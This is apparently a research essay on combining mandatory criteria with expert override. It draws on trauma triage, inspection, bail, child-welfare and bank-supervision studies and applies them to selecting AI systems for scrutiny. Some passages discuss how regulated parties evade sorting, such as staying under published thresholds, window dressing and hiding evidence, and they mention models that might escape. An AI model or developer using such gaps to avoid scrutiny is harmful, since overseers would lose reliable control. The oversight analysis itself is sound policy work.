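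Judgment also did better than the written rules in a German and Swiss study. In *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues (2024) followed 3,754 patients at 12 top-level trauma centers. Ambulance staff called the trauma team 974 times and missed 40 of the 261 severely injured patients. Following the national guideline strictly would have led to 983 calls and 60 misses. The staff also did better when Düsing and colleagues used a second reference standard, based on the treatment patients needed. Some ambulances carried an emergency physician, so the staff's judgment may be better than a typical crew's.

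Results from the western United States are less encouraging. From 2006 to 2008, crews from 47 ambulance agencies in five regions brought in 213,869 injured patients, of whom 41,191 met at least one field triage criterion. "Provider judgment" was the most common criterion, and it was the only one met by about 8,800 of those patients (21.4%). After adjustment for the other criteria, patients who met it had 1.23 times the odds of serious injury, with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.47. That would raise a 4% chance of serious injury to 4.9%. The ratio also varied from place to place. Crews relied heavily on judgment given how little it added to the other criteria, though it did identify some seriously injured people whom those criteria missed.

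### What strict compliance would cost

Michigan's results seem to support enforcing the rules, while England's seem to support letting crews decide. One way to compare them is by the number of needless activations that strict compliance would add for each additional severely injured patient who got the higher level of care. For Michigan, that number is 1.8 (1,311 divided by 728).

The English figures need adjusting first. Fuller and colleagues included every major trauma case they could trace but only a sample of other patients, so 35% of patients in their data had major trauma, although the true prevalence was 3.1%. At that prevalence, 100,000 patients would include 3,100 with major trauma and 96,900 without.

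- The crews sent 446 of 959 major trauma patients to a major trauma center with a call ahead (46.5%), and 95 of 1,798 others (5.3%). Per 100,000 patients, that is 1,442 needed and 5,120 needless activations.
- The mandatory steps of the London checklist would have sent 540 of the 959 (56.3%) and 266 of the 1,798 (14.8%), which is 1,746 needed and 14,336 needless activations.

Replacing the crews' decisions with London's mandatory steps would therefore add 304 needed activations and 9,216 needless ones, or about 30 needless activations for each needed one. The same calculation works for the other two studies.

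| Place | What strict compliance would mean | Severely injured patients gained | Needless cases added | Needless cases per patient gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Full team for everyone who met a measured criterion | 728 | 1,311 | 1.8 |
| England, per 100,000 patients | London's mandatory steps in place of crews' decisions | 304 | 9,216 | 30 |
| Two Dutch regions | Top-level center for every adult who met its criteria | 9 | 424 | 47 |
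| Germany and Switzerland | National guideline in place of crews' decisions | 20 lost | 29 | No gain |

Under the threshold formula, strict compliance is worthwhile if the net benefit of a needed activation (B) is greater than the cost of a needless one (C) multiplied by the number of needless activations that compliance adds for each needed one. If B is 20 times C, a hospital in Michigan should enforce its criteria, but the English and Dutch ambulance services should not.

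Most of the gap between Michigan and England comes from how common severe injuries were. If p is prevalence, the number of needless cases per patient gained is

(rise in overtriage / rise in sensitivity) × (1 − p) / p

In Michigan, about 19% of patients had severe injuries, so the last term is about 4, compared with 31 in England. That difference accounts for a factor of about seven, leaving a factor of only about two to be explained by how well staff chose their exceptions. In the unadjusted English sample, where 35% of patients had severe injuries, the result would have been 1.8, the same as in Michigan.

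The Michigan patients had already been sorted a good deal, since all of them had reached a trauma center and the study excluded anyone with very minor injuries. The English crews, by contrast, were sorting almost everyone with more than a trivial injury.

These ratios are rough, and uncertainty about English prevalence alone puts the English ratio anywhere from 23 to 41. "Severely injured" means a high injury score in Michigan but an expert panel's definition in England, and a needless team call has different consequences from a needless drive to a distant hospital. The English calculation also assumes that crews can't add patients, while the Michigan one keeps the 2,424 full-team calls that staff made for people who met none of the measured criteria. If English crews had to act on the mandatory steps but could still add patients, they would miss fewer people, though the published figures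 don't show how many fewer. All four studies are observational, so they estimate the effects of compliance without testing what happens when a service enforces it.

The effect of prevalence is arithmetic, so it should apply to AI oversight too, although nobody has tested it there. Of the hypothetical overseer's 1,000 systems, 4% need intensive scrutiny, compared with 24% of the 126 that the rule selects. Suppose that staff judge equally well when to depart from the criteria, whether they are sorting all 1,000 systems or sorting the 126 again. Forcing them to comply would cause about 7.5 times as many needless examinations per dangerous system found in the first sort as in the second. This is a reason to allow more discretion in a broad first sort than once a system is on the short list.

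### Whom clinicians miss

English crews had a sensitivity of 81% when sorting children under 16, but 23% when sorting people over 90. In the German and Swiss study, the severely injured patients who did not get the trauma team had a median age of 80, compared with 55 for those who did. In Tromsø, 14 of the 16 missed patients had fallen from a low height, and most had head injuries.

An old person who has fallen at home doesn't look like a trauma victim. Hønsi and colleagues point out that how an injury happened is often the first thing people learn, and it probably shapes what they do next. Doctors also seem to be misled by how an injury happened. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) gave emergency physicians written cases in which stab and gunshot wounds were no more likely than other injuries to need a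 trauma center. The odds of transfer were still 1.73 times as high for patients with those wounds. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the physicians were matching patients to a mental picture of serious trauma.

The written rules have the same weakness, since a blood pressure threshold of 90 catches very few seriously injured older people. Rules and expert judgment tend to miss the same older patients, whereas a designer who combines them probably hopes that each will catch what the other misses.

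Fuller and colleagues raise the possibility that crews may be sparing frail people a long journey that would do them no good. This can't explain everything, because the study's definition of major trauma already takes into account whether a patient could benefit from specialist care. Another possible explanation comes from earlier research, cited by van Rein and colleagues, in which some ambulance staff felt that older patients weren't worth a trauma center's expensive resources. But age didn't always count against patients. Dutch nurses followed the top-level criteria less often for people over 75 in Central Netherlands (62% against 74%), but slightly more often in Brabant (46% against 41%).

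Triage also varies by region. Sensitivity in London was more than twice that in the South West of England. Dutch nurses followed the top-level criteria for 72% of qualifying adults in Central Netherlands but only 42% in Brabant, where the nearest hospital is often a lower-level one. In a survey with a 29% response rate, a third of the Brabant nurses did not know the level of four of the region's 11 lower-level hospitals. Nurses in both regions said they sometimes discussed cases of undertriage but rarely overtriage. Privacy rules generally prevent ambulance staff from finding out what happened to their patients, so they have little chance to learn from either kind of mistake.

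Emergency departments have the same trouble with a different group of patients. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse uses vital signs and judgment to assign each arriving patient to one of five levels. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals with the treatment that patients went on to receive. The nurses put 65.9% of critically ill patients in the top two levels. They undertriaged 3.3% of all visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate at the worst hospital was three times that at the best.

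Here older people did better. Patients aged 80 or over were about a third less likely to be undertriaged than those under 30, after adjustment for vital signs and medical history. Age may be a more obvious warning sign in someone with chest pain than in someone who has fallen. Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be undertriaged than White patients, and also slightly more likely to be overtriaged.

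This is only a guess, but the AI counterpart of a low fall might be a modest model doing routine administrative work, which neither a compute threshold nor an examiner's sense of danger would pick out. The pattern for age reverses between ambulances and emergency departments, so an overseer should measure which systems its own staff miss rather than assume it knows.

The consequences of undertriage depend on what happens next. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients from the same hospitals with one of three emergencies. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure medicine. Those with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, waited 18 minutes longer for an order for a drug to protect it, and left the department an hour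 later. For patients with a major heart attack, undertriage changed the time to order the test that detects it by less than a minute.

The hospitals have a standing protocol under which triage nurses arrange a rapid heart tracing for anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever triage level they assign. A fixed rule requiring a quick test seems to have made up for errors of judgment about priority. Sax and colleagues did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone. Their result still supports, again by inference from medicine, giving a short test to every AI system with some easily visible feature, even if an examiner considers the system a low priority.

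### Deliberate override or failure to notice

Suppose a patient with low blood pressure gets no trauma team. A doctor may have seen the reading and decided the team wasn't needed, which is a downward override, or nobody may have looked at it. The two cases need different remedies, but in most of these studies researchers cannot tell them apart, because they compared decisions afterwards with records that didn't include reasons.

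In the Michigan data, 728 severely injured patients met a criterion but did not get the full team. About 435 of them got a partial team, and 20% of those died. The other 293 or so got only a consultation or no trauma response, and 44% of those died. Whoever called a partial team had recognized a trauma case and chosen a smaller response, and the lower death rate suggests that they often chose sensibly. The cases in the second group look more like oversights, though some of those patients may have been beyond help.

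When he presented the study, Matthew Delano, one of the Michigan researchers, described how such an oversight can happen. A patient arrives from a rural hospital with treatment already under way, and everyone assumes that someone else has done the triage. The patient waits in a corner for an hour and deteriorates. Tignanelli and colleagues suggest other causes. For instance, trainees may miscalculate the coma score, or a doctor already working with a partial team may see no need to call more people when a patient's blood pressure drops.

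In Tromsø, the trauma team leader had heard about nine of the 16 missed patients, so not calling the team was probably a deliberate choice in some of those cases. For eight of the 16, the information that should have triggered a call existed before the patient arrived, but nobody knows whether it reached the person deciding.

Psychologists have a method, signal detection theory, for separating the ability to recognize a serious case from the willingness to act on it. Let h be the share of severely injured patients whom a doctor transfers to a trauma center, and f the share of other patients whom the doctor transfers. Then

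ability = ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(f / (1 − f))

threshold = −ln(f / (1 − f))

A doctor who can tell severely injured patients from others has a high ability score, and one who is reluctant to transfer anyone has a high threshold. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, applied these measures to emergency physicians at Pennsylvania hospitals that are not trauma centers. In a computer simulation, 45 physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of the others. In real records, which were available for 38 of them, the typical physician saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two, and saw 579 others and transferred 15.

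Median ability was similar in the simulation (1.9) and in practice (2.4), but the median threshold was higher in practice (3.4) than in the simulation (0.5). So these physicians could recognize severe injuries fairly well but seldom transferred the patients.

Some of that reluctance may be reasonable. Severe injuries made up half the simulated trauma cases but only about 1.5% of the real ones. When serious cases are rare, a doctor should want stronger evidence before acting. The sample was also small, and physicians' thresholds in the simulation did not predict their thresholds at work. An overseer should therefore be wary of judging examiners by how they handle practice cases.

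The 2012 study by Mohan and colleagues found weaknesses in both physicians' ability to identify patients who needed transfer and their willingness to transfer them. In the study, 168 physicians managed 30 written cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer. The median physician promptly transferred only 20% of those. In about half of the failures, the physician recognized that the patient needed a trauma center but ordered scans first, which the researchers counted as a failure because it delayed the transfer. Some physicians wrote that they resented guidelines or disliked giving up control of a patient. Physicians whose hospitals had no link to a trauma center were more reluctant to transfer, possibly because these hospitals lose revenue when patients leave.

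*Testing the feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary effect of a novel deliberate practice*, a plan for a training trial by the same research group, puts more weight on failures of recognition and names diagnostic error as a major cause of non-compliance. The cause matters because, as the 2012 paper warns, urging physicians to transfer more patients can backfire if they already transfer readily but can't tell who needs it. The result will mostly be overtriage. According to an earlier analysis by the group, meeting the national triage targets in Pennsylvania just by making doctors more willing to transfer would increase transfers fivefold.

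AI oversight may have an advantage here. A patient's blood pressure can change within minutes and a busy nurse can miss the change, but a model's training compute or declared use changes slowly and can be recorded in a register. Software could then flag every system that meets a criterion. If the register is accurate, an examiner could leave out a flagged system only by choosing to, so most of the remaining departures from the rules would be deliberate overrides that the overseer could review.

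## How inspectors, judges and bank supervisors use discretion

Unlike injured patients, AI developers have a stake in how an overseer sorts them, and they can hide evidence and lobby to change the criteria. In this respect, regulated industries are a closer comparison than hospitals. A factory can hide its emissions, an employer can leave injuries out of its records, and a bank can shrink its balance sheet for the day supervisors measure it.

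Courts and child protection agencies are a looser comparison, since defendants and families have little influence over the rules. But their staff see a formula's recommendation when they decide, so researchers can study overrides more directly than in most of the ambulance studies.

### Inspectors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator normally decides which industrial plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested that discretion with an experiment. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The remaining plants got only the inspections the regulator chose to make.

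In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that, with the extra visits, the regulator was more than twice as likely both to inspect a plant in the treatment group and to cite it for breaking a pollution standard. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters (plants with emissions five times the standard), and the treated plants complied only slightly better. The regulator reserved its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, which the random visits were less likely to reach. Duflo and colleagues estimate from 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator that, as a result, the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere.

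That comparison is a little unfair to the random visits, because they came on top of the regulator's own. If inspectors had already been to the worst plants, they had less left to find on an extra visit. Duflo and colleagues therefore modeled how the regulator picks its targets. They found that half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

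Duflo and colleagues conclude that discretion in choosing targets helps enforcement. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, which makes the tripling more striking. But random selection is the weakest alternative to compare discretion with. It uses no information, so any inspector who knows anything about the plants should do better. The experiment doesn't show how discretion would compare with a formula that used the plants' size, industry and past violations.

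The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines how much a better formula for choosing workplaces can achieve. It measures the effect of inspections using an OSHA program that targeted dangerous workplaces and allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

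They then used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. If it had chosen those where a visit would prevent the most injuries, it could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This second result could be useful to an AI overseer, because it is easier to estimate the harm a system might do than the harm that scrutiny would prevent. But ranking by expected harm may work less well for AI, where some of the largest dangers could also be the hardest for an examiner to find.

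All of that gain comes from changing the formula. Johnson and colleagues compared targeting rules with each other and didn't test whether inspectors could have improved on any of them. The regulator's choices did better than random selection in Gujarat, and a good formula did better than a cruder one in the United States, but neither study compared an inspector's choices with a good formula. An AI overseer couldn't use the American method yet, because the method depends on records of many past inspections and injuries, and AI oversight has only a handful of known incidents.

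Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* reports that when the US workplace safety agency chooses targets by injury rate alone, inspectors visit many firms that turn out to comply fully and miss some dangerous ones. Some dangerous firms have low rates because they report inaccurately, and others because their hazards haven't badly hurt anyone yet. The article describes a project to combine inspection results with several dozen other facts about each workplace, including signs of financial turmoil, in the hope that some would serve as warning signs.

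More sophisticated statistics won't fix this without better data, because a formula trained on the injuries that employers report will underestimate the risk at employers who don't report them. AI incident reports have the same weakness. An experienced inspector may notice that a firm's record is too good for the kind of work it does. This is one plausible advantage of discretion over a formula when firms supply the data used to sort them, though neither inspection study measured it.

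### Judges and caseworkers

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often have a computer-generated risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in one American city who could override such a score. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, between October 2016 and March 2020 the city's algorithm gave each defendant a score for the risk of misconduct before trial and a recommendation about release.

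Checking these decisions is difficult because a jailed defendant cannot skip court or commit a new crime, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. The researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done, which was possible because courts assign cases more or less at random to stricter and more lenient judges. An AI overseer has a similar problem in reverse, because it learns most about the systems it examines and may learn nothing about the rest unless something goes wrong.

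Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that these better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

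This is the most discouraging result for relying on expert judgment, whereas English ambulance crews often did better than their checklists. The difference may arise because a crew can see and touch the patient, while a judge has a brief hearing and a file, much of which the algorithm has already used. The algorithm may also be a better formula than the checklists. The bail study can't separate these explanations, and nobody has run the two kinds of test in one setting.

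The part about salient events seems especially relevant to AI. After the break-ins of summer 2026, an examiner might expect every model that can write code to escape next, and miss a less obvious danger such as a model that gives good advice on growing pathogens, though this is a guess by analogy with the judges. It would also be hard to learn which examiners are in the better tenth, because judges decide many cases, while an overseer who can complete 24 full examinations a year would have very few overrides for assessing any examiner.

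**Blame.** Judges' decisions depend on more than the information they have. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation and others did not. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

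If the predictions didn't change, the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with that, although a judge might also take a recommendation as a hint about how to read the score. Either way, a threshold affects officials' decisions as well as sorting cases. An official who leaves a model alone because it falls below a compute threshold can cite the threshold if the model later does harm, while one who overrides the rule and sends the model for scrutiny has to justify that choice to an annoyed developer. On this reasoning, which nobody has tested for AI, officials would override the rule to add scrutiny less often than their information justifies.

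Child welfare screeners have had more success in departing from a formula. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Such workers usually gather details about the people around the child, but they often have to decide without visiting or speaking to the family, and they find it hard to make systematic use of old records about everyone involved (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). A scoring tool can do this quickly, while the worker knows what the caller said.

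A fault in the county's software sometimes made the tool show workers the wrong score, which created an accidental experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on screen with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A follow-up by Chouldechova and the same coauthors (2022) found that workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, so they weren't just ignoring the tool.

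The workers may have disagreed with wrong scores more often than with right ones without noticing any errors. This would happen if they gave the score only some weight, relied otherwise on what callers said, and callers' accounts tended to agree with the correct score. Either way, a worker's independent judgment limits the damage that a broken formula can do. But a worker who came to trust the score completely would stop forming that judgment and provide no protection.

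"Wrong" here also means that the software calculated the score incorrectly. The study therefore supports keeping a person in the process to catch faulty inputs, such as a training compute figure with a misplaced decimal point. It is weaker evidence on whether people can recognize when a correctly calculated score is misleading, which the bail judges mostly failed to do.

Workers may also pay attention to only part of a score's range. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle and paid attention to extreme ones. This is sensible if middling scores carry little information, but otherwise the caseworkers are ignoring useful information where the decision is closest.

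### Bank supervisors

The supervision of very large banks is the case most like AI oversight. A few dozen powerful companies operate across borders, their failure could hurt people who never dealt with them, and such failures are too rare to show whether supervisors picked the right companies. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, has published an annual list of global systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The method for choosing these banks comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision.

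The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the calculation. Each bank gets a score in five equally weighted categories, built from 13 indicators. For each indicator, the bank's score is

10,000 × (the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample)

so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The overall score is the average of the five categories. A bank that reaches 130 points goes on the list, and every further 100 points moves it into a higher bucket with a larger capital requirement. In a sample of 76 banks the average score is about 130, so the cut-off catches banks of roughly average importance or more among the world's largest.

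Araujo, Coffinet and El Fathi (2023), in *A specific regulatory framework for global systemically important banks*, give the scores of the French bank BNP Paribas, based on data for the end of 2021:

| Category | What it covers | BNP Paribas |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 277 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to, borrowing from and securities held across the financial system | 301 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading that others rely on | 226 |
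| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 317 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 603 |
| Overall | Average of the five | 345 |

BNP Paribas's score of 345 falls in the third bucket, which covers scores from 330 to 429 and requires extra capital equal to 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. But supervisors put the bank in the second bucket, where the requirement is 1.5%.

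The Basel Committee's method for identifying global systemically important banks allows "supervisory judgment" in both directions. Supervisors can add a bank whose score is too low to qualify, or move a bank to a different bucket. The Committee says the bar for such changes should be high and expects them to be rare. A proposed change must make a material difference to the bank's treatment and rest on well-documented, verifiable information. It must concern the damage that the bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Committee makes a recommendation, and then the Financial Stability Board and national authorities make the final decision.

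A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose lowering the bank's requirement than to propose raising it. For supervisors from other countries, a proposal to raise the requirement needs the stronger justification. The Committee's stated reason is that it is setting minimum standards. The arrangement also counters the temptation a government may have to spare its own banks and burden their foreign competitors.

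Supervisors put BNP Paribas in a lower bucket because some of its foreign business was within the euro area's banking union. Under a method that the European Central Bank proposed in 2022, they calculate a second score that treats 66% of a bank's exposures within the union as domestic. The argument is that the union has common supervision, so a French bank's business in Italy is less dangerous than its business in Brazil. If BNP Paribas's other scores stayed the same, its cross-border score only had to drop from 603 to 526, or about 13%, to bring its average below the bucket boundary of 330.

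Such departures seem to be rare. Araujo and colleagues describe BNP Paribas as the first bank whose requirement supervisors lowered because of the second score, in a year when the list had 30 banks. *EU exposures carve-out cuts BNPP’s G-Sib surcharge once more* reports that BNP Paribas was the only one of 17 EU banks to benefit the following year too. These two decisions are not a full count, because supervisors can use judgment for other reasons. Anyone could attempt a fuller count, because the Basel Committee publishes both scores and buckets, which makes a bank in the wrong bucket for its score easy to spot. That is a clear advantage over the EU's AI Act, under which a successful rebuttal leaves no public record.

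The override no longer keeps the bank in the lower bucket. BNP Paribas (2026) announced in November that the French supervisor had placed it in the third bucket, with the 2% requirement applying from January 2028. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report, the FSB attributed the year's changes mainly to the size and structure of banks' business. So the bank probably outgrew the adjustment, and supervisors probably didn't withdraw it. A second rule can also limit the effect of an override. A separate European buffer for important banks will reach 2% for BNP Paribas in 2028, and only the higher of the two buffers counts, so the bank's capital buffer would have been the same even if the override had continued. Its limit on borrowing relative to total assets, however, would have been looser.

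The exception may be turning into a rule. The Basel Committee opened a consultation on its method in October 2026, and Mok (2026) reports in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* that the consultation could cement the preferential treatment of European banks. This would be an improvement if the adjustment is right, because the method would apply it to every eligible bank without a special decision. But it would also make an exceptional concession permanent, even if the judgment behind it was wrong.

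Banks can also lower their scores directly. The score uses figures from 31 December, so a bank can shrink some of its business just before that date and expand again in January, which is known as window dressing. The Committee issued final measures against it in October 2026. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, had called the possibility "remote" and argued for less frequent averaging of the figures. They may be right that window dressing is difficult, since each bank's score depends on what other banks do, but their members would bear the cost of reporting more often.

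Araujo and colleagues note that banks in the third and fourth buckets went from 37% of the total score in 2013 to 23% in 2021. They think the rules have worked, but accept that some of the fall may be opportunistic. An overseer who sees fewer AI models above a threshold would face the same doubt about the cause.

### The private-information explanation

The bail study suggests that, in general, experts can improve on a formula when they know something relevant that it leaves out, but usually make its results worse when they only give different weights to facts it already counts.

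The threshold formula uses the likelihood ratio of the expert's reason, which is how many times more common that reason is among dangerous systems than among harmless ones with the same score. Suppose a formula gives an AI system a 4% chance of needing intensive scrutiny, and the overseer's threshold for applying it is 4.8%. An examiner learns from a former employee that the developer skipped its usual tests. If such reports are twice as common for dangerous systems as for harmless ones with the same score, the chance rises to 7.7% and the examiner should override the formula's result. If the examiner is worried only because the model is very large, and the formula already includes training compute, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 4%.

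This assumes that the formula gives each fact roughly the right weight. If it doesn't, an expert who reweighs the facts can do better. The criteria for selecting AI systems are so new that their weights are mostly guesses, so a compute threshold that nobody has checked against outcomes deserves less deference than a bail algorithm fitted to thousands of past cases.

The other studies support the explanation to different degrees:

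- **Gujarat** is consistent with it, since the regulator knew something about the plants and a random draw used none of it. But the experiment had no formula for the regulator to reweigh, so it tests only half of the explanation.
- **The OSHA study** doesn't test it, because the researchers compared formulas. It does suggest that an expert's advantage can shrink, since a formula can take in facts that once only an inspector would have considered.
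- **Child welfare** fits with a change. The workers may have had nothing that the tool was designed to leave out. What they had was a separate source of information that a software fault couldn't corrupt.
- **Albright's bail study** does not fit. Decisions changed when neither the judge's information nor the formula's had changed, which points to incentives.
- **The BNP Paribas decision** does not fit well either. Everyone knew that the banking union existed, and the adjustment openly reweighs cross-border business that the score already counts. Its defenders would say that the formula had drawn the border in the wrong place. No outcome can settle whether they are right, because nobody can observe how much damage the bank's failure would have done.

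The explanation is therefore better supported as a warning against reweighing a well-tested formula than as a complete account of discretion. It also has a limit that matters more for AI than for bail. Private information improves a decision only if the person who holds it wants the right answer, or if someone else can check what that person says. A model's developer has the most private information about it, but can choose which facts to reveal and has a strong incentive to reveal the reassuring ones. The explanation alone would still make the developer the best party to override the criteria.

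## Comparing ways to combine rules and judgment

A designer who has a set of mandatory criteria can let experts add systems to the list for intensive scrutiny, remove systems from it, do both, or do neither. The designer can also drop the criteria and leave every decision to the experts. Each of these five designs has advantages, and the choice depends mostly on how harmful it is to miss a system that needs scrutiny and how good the experts are.

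### The case for each design

Using rules alone makes most sense where overrides make predictions worse. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under supervision by American federal probation officers after a conviction in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. A 15-item scoring tool assigned each person one of four risk levels, and officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upward. Among the people whose level they changed, the area under the ROC curve for predicting rearrest within two years was 0.67 with the tool's levels and 0.56 with the officers' levels, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Nearly half of the overrides came from a policy on sex offenders, and these reduced accuracy the most. But even when officers overrode the tool for their own reasons, the area fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Their most common reason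 was a substance abuse problem, which the tool already counts.

The result is weaker evidence against the officers' judgment than it appears. Some officers may have moved people to a higher level because a new offense would be more serious, not because it was more likely, and a count of all rearrests doesn't measure seriousness. Closer supervision may also have prevented some rearrests. Cohen and colleagues reject this possibility because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels, but the two rates had to be equal because both sets cover the same people.

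Judgment alone is most attractive when nobody has tested the criteria, or when the danger is too new for anyone to have written criteria for it. It also gives developers no published threshold to stay under. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that scores calculated from vital signs did about as well as trained triage nurses. Fuller and colleagues cite reviews in which clinicians' judgment does about as well as decision aids, while Cohen and colleagues cite 60 years of research in which formulas beat unstructured judgment. AI examiners lack the nurses' experience of thousands of patients and have no tested formula to compare their judgment with, so designers can learn little about them from either body of research.

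If experts can add cases but not remove them, as under the American trauma team criteria, the worst they can do is cause unnecessary examinations. Their mistakes are also discovered, because every system they add gets a full examination. But a system that an expert wrongly clears may not attract attention again until it does harm.

Allowing only downward overrides suits an overseer who is short of examiners, because experts need to read only the files of flagged systems. The best evidence for this approach comes from the Dutch ambulance nurses, who were nearly always right when they took a qualifying adult to another hospital.

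If experts can both add systems that a rule missed and exempt systems that it selected, they can act on what they know whether it favors or opposes intensive oversight. This can work well, as it did for ambulance crews in the English West Midlands. By Fuller and colleagues' figures, crews decided to send patients to a major trauma center with a call ahead 21 times as often for major trauma patients as for others. Major trauma patients met the service's mandatory criteria only 3.7 times as often as others. However, a rule that experts can overrule in both directions is only advice, and it differs from judgment alone mainly if someone has to justify each departure.

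### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the rule is weaker than the one in earlier examples. An overseer is responsible for 1,000 AI systems, 30 of which are "dangerous", meaning that they need intensive scrutiny. The rule has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 18 dangerous systems and 97 harmless ones.

Experts who review the unflagged systems find half of the 12 dangerous ones that the rule missed, but also select 5% of the 873 harmless ones. Experts who review the flagged systems clear 60% of the 97 harmless ones, but also 15% of the 18 dangerous ones. For judgment alone, the example assumes that experts sort all 1,000 systems as accurately as they sort the unflagged ones, with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is close to the record of English ambulance crews.

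| Design | Dangerous systems found | Dangerous systems missed | Needless examinations | All examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 18 | 12 | 97 | 115 |
| Rule with upward override | 24 | 6 | 141 | 165 |
| Rule with downward override | 15.3 | 14.7 | 39 | 54 |
| Rule with both | 21.3 | 8.7 | 82 | 104 |
| Judgment alone | 15 | 15 | 49 | 64 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of systems. As in the threshold formula, let B be the net benefit of examining a dangerous system and C the cost of examining a harmless one. Downward override saves 58.2 needless examinations and loses 2.7 dangerous systems, so it pays if 58.2C is more than 2.7B, or

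B / C < 58.2 / 2.7 = 21.6

Upward override finds 6 more dangerous systems at the price of 43.65 needless examinations, so it pays if

B / C > 43.65 / 6 = 7.3

If catching a dangerous system is worth fewer than 7.3 needless examinations to an overseer, the overseer should therefore allow only downward overrides. If it is worth more than 21.6, the overseer should allow only upward overrides, and between those values, both. The rule alone is never the best design here. It could be best only if the experts were so poor that the break-even point was higher for upward overrides than for downward ones.

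The five designs can also be put on one scale. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives a measure that doctors use to compare prediction rules, called net benefit. For a whole group of systems it comes to

dangerous systems found − needless examinations × (C / B)

| Design | B = 5C | B = 15C | B = 50C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | −1.4 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Rule with upward override | −4.1 | 14.6 | **21.2** |
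| Rule with downward override | **7.5** | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Rule with both | 4.8 | **15.8** | 19.7 |
| Judgment alone | 5.3 | 11.8 | 14.0 |

Examining nothing scores zero, so at B = 5C the rule alone is worse than no scrutiny. Judgment alone always scores a little lower than the rule with downward override, but a slightly better expert would change that.

These figures leave out the experts' time. Experts must look at 885 unflagged systems for upward override, but only the 115 flagged ones for downward override. If each look takes a fiftieth as long as an examination, the break-even point rises from 7.3 to 10.2 for upward override and falls only from 21.6 to 20.7 for downward override.

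The invented experts may also be too good at finding what the rule missed. In Michigan, according to Tignanelli and colleagues, staff called the full trauma team for 5.3% of patients who met none of the measured criteria, which is about the rate of additions assumed here. Their published figures imply that these calls reached only 10% to 16% of the severely injured patients in that group, whereas the example assumes half. Some of the calls probably followed criteria that the data didn't record, which would make pure judgment look better than it was. If the example's experts were only as accurate as the Michigan staff, the break-even point for upward override would rise from 7.3 to about 23 (or anywhere from 16 to 35, given rounding in the published percentages). The range in which both powers are worth having would then shrink or disappear.

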